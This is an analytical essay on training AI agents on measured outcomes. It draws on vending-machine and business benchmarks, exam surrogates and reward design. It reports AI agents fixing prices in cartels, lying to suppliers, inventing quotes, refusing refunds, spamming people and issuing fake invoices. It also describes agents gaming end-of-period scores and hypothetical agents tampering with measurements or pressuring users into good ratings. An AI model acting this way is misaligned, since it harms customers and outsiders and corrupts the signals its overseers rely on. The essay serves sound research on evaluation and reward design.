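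In a companion test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, but are scored separately. The balances below are averages over five or six solo games, and the conduct described comes from both solo and Arena games.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers, withheld refunds |
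| Claude Opus 4.8 | Less than Opus 4.6 | Fixed prices less often; no lies found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games, invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No cartels, but invented quotes and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No cartels, but lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

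The Claude models come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI. The September 2026 results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models often misremember prices, so the testers count a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made up the number.

Some of the misconduct involved small sums. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point, Opus 5 noted in its reasoning that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

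*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a cartel between Opus 5 and its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, since all of them were paying $1.50 a bottle. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Customers saved one cent a bottle. Opus 5 then matched the price, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5. Management sent the same noncommittal reply to every report and never intervened.

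The balance also leaves out the cost of running the agent. A simulated year cost $810 in computing fees for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would shrink Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

These agents were instructed to make money, and it isn't known whether their developers also trained them on profit. Vending-Bench therefore shows which tactics capable models already use when told that only the balance counts, but not what training on profit would do. Training them on the balance would select among those tactics according to how much money each made.

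The simulation may also make the conduct look worse than it would be elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Yet the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. The testers speculate that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect an offence, but warn against reading too much into one evaluation.

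### Does honesty cost money?

The least honest models don't earn the most, which suggests that dishonesty isn't the main route to profit. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance in the table and never lied. Fable 5 misbehaved more than Opus 4.8 and started every cartel in five arena games, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to collude.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Opus models but ended with a much lower balance. The model lost its money in ways that had little to do with honesty, even though the results look like a trade-off between honesty and profit. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one game for a "membership", and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also did much better when the testers had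 it write less reasoning, perhaps because it then had to condense its memory less often.

Opus 4.8's better conduct wasn't secure either. When it declined to do something unethical, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often written about ethics. If the risk of punishment restrains an agent, its conduct could change once it learns that nobody punishes it.

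Giving up cartels can't explain the drop of about $1,950 from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, because the balances come from solo games, where an agent has no rivals to fix prices with. Opus 5.5 also still lied to suppliers, so it hadn't given up every dishonest way of saving money.

Comparing models is a weak test because models that differ in honesty also differ in skill. A better experiment would run one model through many games and, in a randomly chosen half, add an instruction to be honest. The difference in balance between the two halves would estimate how much money honesty costs that model.

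Training also works on one model at a time, so its effect depends on whether the agent in training earns more when it lies, even if GPT-6 Astra earns more without lying. Individual lies clearly can pay. In one game, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its first supplier had refused, and the second supplier matched the false quote. That saves about $350 on every thousand sodas. Refusing a valid refund also saves money immediately, unless the customer can do something about it. Training on the balance would therefore reinforce both habits, even if a more skilful agent didn't need them.

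### Real shops

Real businesses, whose customers can walk away, have been harder for agents to run. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and told it to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the attempt as a failure that came close to success. People can also exploit the agent. In a later test, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a vending machine to give away its whole stock.

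Andon Labs has since opened larger premises, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* describes how an agent called Luna chose the stock, negotiated with suppliers and arranged internet service and rubbish collection. Five months later, a reporter found no customers there and the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One visit is weak evidence of how much business the shop does, but the losses are not in dispute.

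At the company's café in Stockholm, the agent's first month would have earned a high reward based on sales but a very low one based on cash flow. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in mid-May, about a month after the opening. Three days earlier, Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) had reported $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 gone from a budget of $21,000. The agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Its handlers attributed the losses partly to setup costs.

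Sales and profit also ranked agents differently in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* in December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports the revenue in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
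| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2's business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, had both the highest revenue, $338 from two sales, and the biggest loss, $503. GPT-6.2 Astra won by spending very little. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), the testers thought its choice to do almost nothing was based more on pessimism than on data.

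All 15 businesses lost money, so a business that never opened would have scored higher. Over three days, profit mostly rewards spending little, because advertising and set-up costs come first and any profit from them comes later. An agent trained on this score would learn to do nothing, which is harmless but isn't what an owner wants. The results also show little about which model manages best, because each model ran only five businesses and Christmas distorted the market.

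The three models behaved fairly well towards outsiders, though Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. The rules probably helped, since they banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds.

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, ran similar tests with fewer restrictions. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow an existing phone app. The agent lied and sent spam, gained five users and earned nothing. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible and left them running for 72 hours.

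They too earned nothing, but they caused trouble for many people. They sent 2,797 spam emails in total. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them so aggressively that one complained in public. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it used a payment service to send strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

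Nobody paid those invoices, so a reward based on money received would have given Qwen nothing for them, while one based on money billed would have ranked it first of the seven. But even a reward based on money received would not have penalised the agents for the invoices or the spam. If one stranger in a thousand had paid, training would have reinforced the practice, and the reward would have ignored the time the other 999 spent dealing with it.

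### Charging the agent for harm to others

A developer could subtract those costs from the reward. If $h_k$ is the estimated harm to group $k$, such as customers, suppliers or the recipients of emails, the reward becomes

$$R = \text{profit} - \sum_k h_k$$

For the water sellers, the charge for harm to customers would be $31.50, more than the $22 gained from fixing prices. El and Zou recommend incentives of this kind, and economists have long proposed taxing pollution on the same principle.

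Measuring $h_k$ is difficult. Refused refunds and unsolicited emails are easy to count, but someone has to decide how much each one harms the person affected. The harm from a cartel depends on what the price would have been without it, which nobody observes. Customers can't report that harm either, because they can't tell from a $2.15 bottle of water that sellers agreed on the price.

Banning conduct that is nearly always wrong takes less information than charging for it. The company could use software to check each price the agent quotes in an email against the company's invoices, and block the email if they disagree. This would have stopped Opus 5.5's false claim about sodas, but not a lie about something the records don't cover. Model providers can also refuse certain kinds of training. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election messages through its own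 service, but it had no similar restriction on training for sales.

A business that gains from its agent's price-fixing has little commercial reason to add either the charge or the ban. In drug trials, regulators require companies to record serious harms whether or not the main endpoint includes them. An equivalent rule for selling agents would require companies to keep the agents' messages to suppliers and rivals and let competition authorities inspect them. The messages may contain detailed evidence of a cartel that doesn't show up in the accounts.

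## Exam results and other early stand-ins for late outcomes

A language tutor that had to wait two years to find out whether its lessons had worked would need twenty years to make ten successive updates. Even a yearly national exam is a slow test of new teaching software, as Nam, Chandak and Brunskill (2024) point out in *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions*. They would prefer to watch students for three weeks and predict their end-of-year marks. Researchers have done something similar with batteries. By predicting a battery's life from its early behaviour, they cut the time needed to compare charging methods from 500 days to 16.

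Delay also makes it hard for the training procedure to assign credit, because a final mark is one number that follows hundreds of lessons and doesn't show which of them helped. An earlier signal eases both problems if it predicts the outcome people want.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses, so the best students can't choose the best professors. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this to compare professors of introductory calculus. All students in the course sit the same exams, and each professor marks one question for every student, so a lenient professor can't raise only their own students' marks. Students must then take mathematics, physics and engineering courses that build on calculus. Carrell and West could therefore estimate each professor's effect on their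 students' marks in both calculus and the later courses.

A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus marks raised them by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on marks in later courses was about the same size. But professors who did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh for calculus marks and sixth in students' evaluations.

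Students taught calculus by professors with more than three years' experience scored lower in that course and higher in later ones. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may stick closely to the exam material, which every professor sees in advance, while experienced ones teach more broadly. Students gave better evaluations to professors who raised calculus marks and worse ones to those who raised later marks. Adding student satisfaction to an exam-based reward would therefore have favoured much the same professors as exam results alone.

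The evidence that these professors harmed later learning is weaker than the rankings suggest. The model's direct estimate of how the two effects vary together implies a correlation of only about −0.15, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

The rankings use estimates for individual professors, which can be negatively correlated even when the true effects are unrelated. In the model, other influences on a class's performance affect its calculus and later marks almost equally. If a class does better in calculus than in later courses, the estimates therefore tend to show the professor raising calculus marks and lowering later ones. The results for experience and student evaluations depend on the same estimates. The study therefore provides no evidence that a professor's effect on calculus marks lasted, and only tentative evidence that raising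 those marks reduced later learning.

### Practising with an AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found clearer harm in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Some students received GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others received GPT Tutor, whose instructions were meant to protect learning. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with no AI.

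When the researchers then took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. Bastani and colleagues explain that students without the safeguards used the AI as a crutch during practice.

A practice grade earned with AI measures what the student and the AI can do together. A developer who used that grade as a reward would have preferred GPT Base to no AI, although GPT Base left students worse at working alone. Homework completion has the same weakness. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

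Average marks can also hide differences between students. Lehmann (2024) observed in *AI Meets the Classroom* that language models widen the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge. A tutor rewarded for the class average could therefore earn a high reward while its weakest students fell further behind.

### Test scores and adult earnings

Some test scores predict benefits many years later. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) linked the school records of about a million American children to their tax records as adults. They measured each teacher's value-added, meaning the teacher's effect on test scores after adjusting for differences between pupils, such as earlier scores.

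Pupils who spent one year with a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure were 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at age 20 (the average was 37%). At 28 they earned 1.3% more. The researchers estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value.

Teachers weren't randomly assigned, so Chetty and colleagues checked the college result in a second way. When a teacher with high value-added leaves a school, the next year's pupils in that grade have worse teaching on average but should otherwise resemble the pupils before them. Comparing these successive years gave almost the same effect on college attendance, 0.86 percentage points. This method was too imprecise to test the effect on earnings, so the earnings estimate depends on the adjustment for pupils' characteristics.

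These findings are compatible with the Air Force Academy results. The teachers' effects on test scores also faded quickly in the following grades, and the benefit reappeared only in adulthood. Researchers who stopped after two years would have concluded that little had lasted. Later course marks are themselves a surrogate for what people eventually want from education, and nobody has reported how the Academy's professors affected their students' careers.

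The measures also differ because pupils in the American school district took their tests without AI help, whereas the practice grades in the AI experiment included the AI's work. Chetty and colleagues calculated value-added from old records, and they warn that it may become less informative once schools use it to judge teachers. Their result is also an average over many teachers, some of whom may have raised scores in ways that did pupils no good. An AI tutor trained on test scores could learn the same methods.

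A company that rewards a tutor for exam marks can reduce the reward for such methods by testing learners without AI, on questions that neither they nor the tutor have seen. Carrell and West mention a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to pay teachers according to their pupils' results on tests with entirely new questions each time, so that teachers earn nothing by coaching pupils on old answers.

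### The surrogate index

One exam mark leaves out a lot, but a company can record many other things soon after a course ends. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome. If $X$ is what researchers know about a person beforehand, $S$ is the set of early measures and $T$ is the late outcome, the index is

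$$h(x, s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old records}}[\,T \mid X = x, S = s\,]$$

Researchers first fit $h$ to old records of people whose late outcomes are known. They then run a new randomised experiment, record only the early measures, and calculate the index for each participant. The estimated effect on the late outcome is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[h(X,S) \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[h(X,S) \mid Z=0]$$

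Suppose old records show that learners' Spanish scores after two years are, on average, 10 points plus half their exam mark plus 2 points for each weekly hour they practise by choice after the course. A company then compares two tutors:

| | Old tutor | New tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Average exam mark | 60 | 70 |
| Weekly hours of voluntary practice | 4 | 1 |
| Predicted score after two years | 48 | 47 |

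The exam mark alone would favour the new tutor. The index predicts a small loss, because the new tutor's learners have nearly stopped practising.

The calculation is valid under three assumptions:

- **Ignorability:** among people with the same $X$, who receives the treatment is unrelated to how they would have done. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** once researchers know $X$ and $S$, the treatment tells them nothing more about $T$. This is the Prentice criterion, applied to all the early measures together.
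- **Comparability:** people with the same $X$ and $S$ have the same average $T$ in the old records and in the new experiment.

Adding early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each may capture a way the treatment affects the late outcome that the others miss. In the example, surrogacy would still fail if the new tutor drilled exam questions, because learners who scored 70 would know less Spanish than earlier learners with the same mark. Comparability could fail if the old records came from a time when learners had more reason to keep up their Spanish.

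Online companies have adopted the method because they run many experiments and can't wait months for each result. Nam and colleagues cite a study at an online entertainment provider in which an index let the company run much shorter experiments.

Another problem with using the index as a reward is that it depends on $X$. Margueritte and colleagues note that clinical trials generally don't accept endpoints that include patients' characteristics before treatment, partly because someone could use them to manipulate the estimated effect. The two groups in a randomised comparison start out alike, but an agent that could influence who signed up would earn more by attracting able learners than by teaching better. The company could prevent this by rewarding the agent only for the difference between its learners and a randomly chosen control group.

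### Correcting for hidden common causes

Streaming subscribers with more free time watch more and are less likely to cancel. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, use this example to show how an index can mislead. If the old records don't include free time, the index counts the effect of free time as an effect of viewing, so it overstates the benefit of getting people to watch more.

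A change could even increase viewing while losing subscribers. Suppose half the users are loyal and will stay regardless, while the other half are thinking of leaving. A new design adds five hours of viewing a week among the loyal users. It cuts viewing by one hour a week among the others, and an extra 2% of them cancel. Average viewing rises by two hours a week, but the service loses an extra 1% of its users.

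A company that has run many experiments can correct for differences in viewers' free time. Each experiment changed viewing for a randomly chosen group, so any differences in free time between groups are due to chance. The company can then compare the experiments' effects on viewing with their effects on cancellations, much as medical researchers do across trials.

The difficulty is that most online experiments barely change anything, so chance differences between groups can be larger than the real effects. A group that happens to include people with more free time will both watch more and cancel less. Suppose viewing has no effect on whether people stay, and that both measures are in standard units. The true effects on viewing have a variance of 0.01 across experiments, chance adds 0.02, and the chance differences in retention are half as large as those in viewing. A line fitted to the group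 averages then has a slope of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.01 + 0.02} \approx 0.33$$

when the correct slope is zero. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help.

Bibaut and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the users in each group. In the simplest version, with two halves, the slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\, \bar T_{a,1}}{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\, \bar S_{a,1}}$$

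where $\bar S_{a,0}$ is average viewing in the first half of group $a$, and $\bar S_{a,1}$ and $\bar T_{a,1}$ are average viewing and retention in the second half. Different people are in the two halves, so an unusual amount of free time in one is unrelated to retention in the other. Only the effects of the experiment are common to both.

The correction still assumes that the effect of viewing on retention doesn't depend on how a user's viewing responds to the change. The design that pleased loyal users and annoyed the rest violates this assumption, so the company could still be wrong about whether the design raises or lowers retention.

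### Value functions

Reinforcement learning has its own way of dealing with delay. A chess program doesn't need to finish a game to learn that losing its queen was a mistake, because it can estimate its chance of winning from each position. This estimate is a value function, the average total reward $G$ to expect from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows policy $\pi$:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid \text{current state} = s\,]$$

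A surrogate index, like a value function, predicts a later result from what is known now and is learned from cases where the result is known. An AI tutor's training could use a value function to predict each learner's final mark after every lesson. If a lesson raised the prediction from 61 to 63, training could credit the tutor with two points immediately.

A value function is safer than a fixed index if final outcomes keep arriving. When learners with a predicted mark of 63 score only 58, training lowers the prediction for similar learners. If the company stops collecting final marks, nothing corrects the error, and the tutor can learn to do whatever raises the prediction.

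The value of a state also depends on what the agent does next, which is why the formula includes $\pi$. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, show that a surrogate index ignores this dependence. The index suits a course of job training, which ends before researchers take the early measures, but not a medicine that patients take for years or an assistant that people keep using.

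Suppose a new tutor adds one point to a learner's Spanish score in every month of use, and the gains don't fade. After a three-month experiment, its learners are three points ahead. In the old records, learners who were three points ahead at that stage stayed three points ahead, so the index predicts a lead of three points after two years. This is the effect of using the tutor for three months and then stopping. Learners who keep using it for the full two years will be 24 points ahead.

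The error can also hide harm. Nam and colleagues cite evidence that frequent reminders to exercise can make people more active at first and then less active, or lead them to abandon the programme. An index measured in the first few weeks would record the early increase in activity but miss the later decline or dropout.

Tran and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how people move from one state to the next while the treatment continues, then chain these steps to predict the long run. This works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next and people keep moving between states in the same way after the experiment. Nam and colleagues object that a short experiment may never reach the states that matter later, such as the point where people grow tired of reminders. They combine complete histories of older policies with the first steps of the new one,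 and their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods in simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging. But the older histories have to cover the situations the new policy leads to, and an agent that has found an unusual way to raise its reward may take people into situations no earlier policy reached.

### A simulated wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests how well agents cope with delay in a simulated business. In its SMB Bench, an agent spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with regular accounts. Each morning the agent starts a new conversation, with access only to its own notes and the business records. It compares suppliers' offers, places orders and decides which customers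 to protect against shortages. If stock runs out, the simulator covers protected orders by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

Vending-Bench also runs for a long simulated period, but SMB Bench isolates the delayed effects of the agent's own decisions. In some quarters, restaurants that receive less than they ordered gradually order less. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler loses two thirds of an account's volume. Empty shelves also distort the sales records. If a shop sells 9 kg on a day when its shelf is empty for half the opening hours, demand was probably nearer 18 kg. An agent that relies on recorded sales will order too little again.

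In early experiments, Bansal and colleagues trained a model on a score for how well it restocked onions each morning. Training raised the score, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The gains didn't carry over to other stores.

Each onion order affected costs that the daily score left out. Products on the same truck share a delivery fee, stock bought today may spoil later in the week, and cash spent on onions can't pay for anything else. The score encouraged large orders of one item, and the warehouse turned away produce it had no room for, up to 306 cases in a quarter in some early prototypes. The model could get a high score at the business's expense without deceiving anyone, just by getting better at ordering onions.

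### Gaming the end of the quarter

Scoring the whole 90 days solves that problem but creates another in the last few days. An agent could stop paying for emergency purchases near the end and let restaurants run short. The savings would count towards its score, but most of the lost orders would come after scoring ended.

Bansal and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a reserve for lost customers. If short deliveries have shrunk an account's orders, the score loses 30% of the price of the missing demand over the next 28 days. For a restaurant whose orders have fallen from $100 to $40 a day, the reserve is roughly

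$$28 \times \$60 \times 0.30 = \$504$$

They also write off stock that the business can't expect to sell before it spoils, so an agent can't improve the closing accounts by filling the warehouse. In one training run, the agent made more from operations than it did in the other runs that started from the same morning. But it had ordered almost 3.5 tonnes of produce in the last five days, and an $808 write-off for unsold stock helped push its final score below that of the run it had to beat.

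The reserve is a simple value function, written by hand and applied on the last day. In general, a score over a fixed period can include the estimated value of whatever the agent leaves behind:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{d=0}^{89} \text{profit}_d + V(\text{state at the close})$$

The estimate $V$ is itself a surrogate. The designers of a simulation know how customers react, but a real wholesaler would have to estimate it. If a lost restaurant would have stayed for ten years, a 28-day reserve is far too small. An end-of-course exam needs a similar correction, because a tutor can raise marks by cramming in the final week but leave the learner unwilling to continue. The surrogate index in the Spanish example corrected for this by counting voluntary practice after the course.

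### Results for 16 models

Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models on six businesses, each under three conditions: a normal quarter, a quarter in which restaurants reacted to short deliveries, and one in which the cheapest supplier also became unreliable from day 21. They compared the models with a fixed rule that ordered enough to cover expected sales until delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half. The table gives average profit per quarter.

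| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | With delayed customer losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| **Fixed rule** | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,427 | $9,764 | $3,259 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $2,560 | $9,336 | −$827 |
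| Gemini 4 Argon | $1,501 | $4,597 | −$46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |
| Muse Ember | −$5,383 | $4,108 | −$10,128 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −$5,669 | $4,541 | −$10,774 |
| GLM 5.3 | −$6,454 | $2,250 | −$10,806 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −$7,440 | $480 | −$11,400 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | −$8,291 | $2,701 | −$13,786 |
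| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average. In normal quarters 15 of the 16 models made money, but only five did when short deliveries drove customers away. A more elaborate set of rules, based on how experienced wholesalers work, earned $10,795 without any knowledge of the future, so the models have plenty of room to improve.

Models often noticed a problem but didn't act on it. The researchers examined 323 quarters with delayed customer losses, played by nine of the models. In 69 of them, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders, but it then protected all six accounts within three days in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted in time. A reward for correct diagnoses would therefore have been a poor stand-in for profit.

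Training on results through the end of the quarter worked better than training on the onion score, though the improvement was uncertain. Bansal and colleagues restarted stronger models' saved games between days 60 and 85 and had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, play each one to the end four times. A run earned a reward only if it finished with more profit than the original game.

On a business the model hadn't seen, the trained version lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained version. The standard error of the difference was $1,133, so the improvement of $1,489 could be due to chance. The trained model reversed its decisions to protect customers once a quarter, instead of about six times. But it kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases to honour those commitments, nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

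Restarting the simulation from a saved morning shortens the delay to between 5 and 30 simulated days and lets the model try several decisions under identical conditions. A real wholesaler can't return to day 60 and treat its customers differently.

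## Tampered measurements and user feedback as a correction

In most of the failures described so far, the recorded number was accurate but measured the wrong thing. Encainide and flecainide did suppress extra heartbeats, and students who practised with AI did get higher practice grades. A reward can also fail because something has interfered with the measurement, so the number is no longer accurate.

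Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, gave examples of such interference in an April 2025 critique of Silver and Sutton's proposal. An agent rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. An agent teaching Spanish could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

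If $M$ is the recorded number, $Q$ is the quantity it should record and $E$ is the recording error, a change of policy has the effect

$$\Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

Validating a surrogate means finding out how $\Delta Q$ relates to $\Delta T$, usually assuming that $\Delta E$ is close to zero. With the paint shaker, $\Delta M$ might be 10,000 steps a day while $\Delta Q$ is zero.

| Signal | Accurate number, wrong target | Tampered measurement |
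|---|---|---|
| Steps | The user gives up swimming to walk more | A machine shakes the tracker |
| Exam mark | The tutor drills likely questions | The tutor bribes the examiner |
| Profit | The agent fixes prices with rivals | The agent records sales that never happened |
| Satisfaction | The user enjoys advice that harms them later | The agent pressures the user into a good rating |

Some cases are hard to classify. A tracker may count sedation as sleep, and whether that number is wrong depends on whether "sleep" means being unconscious or getting proper rest. Another of Byrnes's examples, an agent that forces the user into endless cardio training on pain of death, involves no tampering, because the user would really take the steps.

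The two problems need different remedies. A developer can fix a wrong target by choosing a better measure, but even a perfect measure is unsafe if the agent can tamper with it. An agent that can edit a hospital's records, for example, can also edit the number of deaths. To deal with tampering, the developer has to protect the instrument or compare its readings with those of another that the agent can't reach.

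### Why drug trials mostly escape tampering

Drugs sometimes distort a measurement by accident. Dapsone, a treatment for leprosy, shortens the life of red blood cells, which leaves them less time to pick up sugar. A patient's HbA1c can therefore fall while their blood sugar stays the same. Doctors who know this can avoid the distortion by measuring blood sugar directly, because the drug's effects don't change in response to the new test.

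Trials also guard against people distorting the measurements. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so hope and expectation affect reports from the treated and control groups about equally. For outcomes that need judgement, such as whether an episode of chest pain was a heart attack, many trials use a committee that doesn't know which treatment the patient received. These protections can fail, since side effects can reveal who is on the drug and staff can falsify records, but the treatment can't plan ways around them.

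An AI assistant can tamper with the measurements that determine its reward. It may have access to the software that stores the readings, and it talks to the person whose satisfaction is part of its score. The human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace is harder to manipulate when it comes from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas it can adapt to each user. A paid annotator hasn't experienced the consequences of the advice, but is closer to an independent assessor than the user is.

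### How the bi-level reward would work

In Silver and Sutton's bi-level reward, user feedback is meant to correct a badly chosen measure. The agent maximises the output of a network that combines measured signals, and the network is adjusted using users' occasional reports of how satisfied they are.

Silver and Sutton sketch this idea but don't specify an algorithm for the adjustment. In a simple version, a user might ask to get fitter, and the network would start by giving one point for each beat per minute that their resting heart rate falls. The agent could recommend hard or moderate training.

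| | Fall in heart rate | Change in reported energy | Reward at first | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training every day | 8 beats | −2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate training | 4 beats | +1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The agent learns from thousands of heart-rate readings, and at first it recommends hard training because that earns twice as much reward. The exhausted user reports a satisfaction of 3. From a few such reports, the network learns to add two points of reward for each point of energy. Moderate training then earns more, so the agent recommends it instead.

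Silver described something similar in an April 2025 interview on Google DeepMind's podcast. The system might begin with resting heart rate, learn from feedback that the user also cares about anxiety, and add that to the mixture. The interviewer, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise heart rate could aim for zero. Silver answered that the user could report starting to feel uncomfortable, and the system would adapt. But he said that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

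The scheme's main advantage is that the user doesn't have to know which measure is wrong, only that they feel worse. It can also correct the reward for one person. For example, a trial can show that exercise advice works on average, but the agent can't learn from it that this user has a bad knee.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes replies that satisfaction is another signal the agent can influence. Suppose the agent tells the exhausted user that exhaustion proves the programme is working, and their satisfaction with hard training rises from 3 to 9. The adjustment would now favour hard training, although the user's body is no better off. Byrnes expects much worse from a very capable agent, such as forcing people to give positive feedback or altering them to show fewer signs of distress.

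How directly the agent gains from influencing the user's feedback depends on its design. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that this feedback could be treated as the agent's overall objective, with the reward network as a means of achieving it. An agent built that way would benefit immediately from influencing the feedback, whereas one that maximises only the network's current output would gain nothing immediately from flattering the user. But adjusting the network in response to feedback still favours whatever produces satisfied reports, and an agent that plans over months could learn that contented users don't cause its reward to change.

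Byrnes also doubts that any available reward would be safe. He imagines a system that chooses weights for perhaps 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He argues that if every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing between them would not help.

This argument is weaker against a reward that keeps changing than against one that stays fixed. A combination can be disastrous if an agent pursues it to the limit, yet harmless if the user complains after a week and its weights change. Silver and Sutton's defence therefore depends on harm building up slowly enough for people to notice and reverse it.

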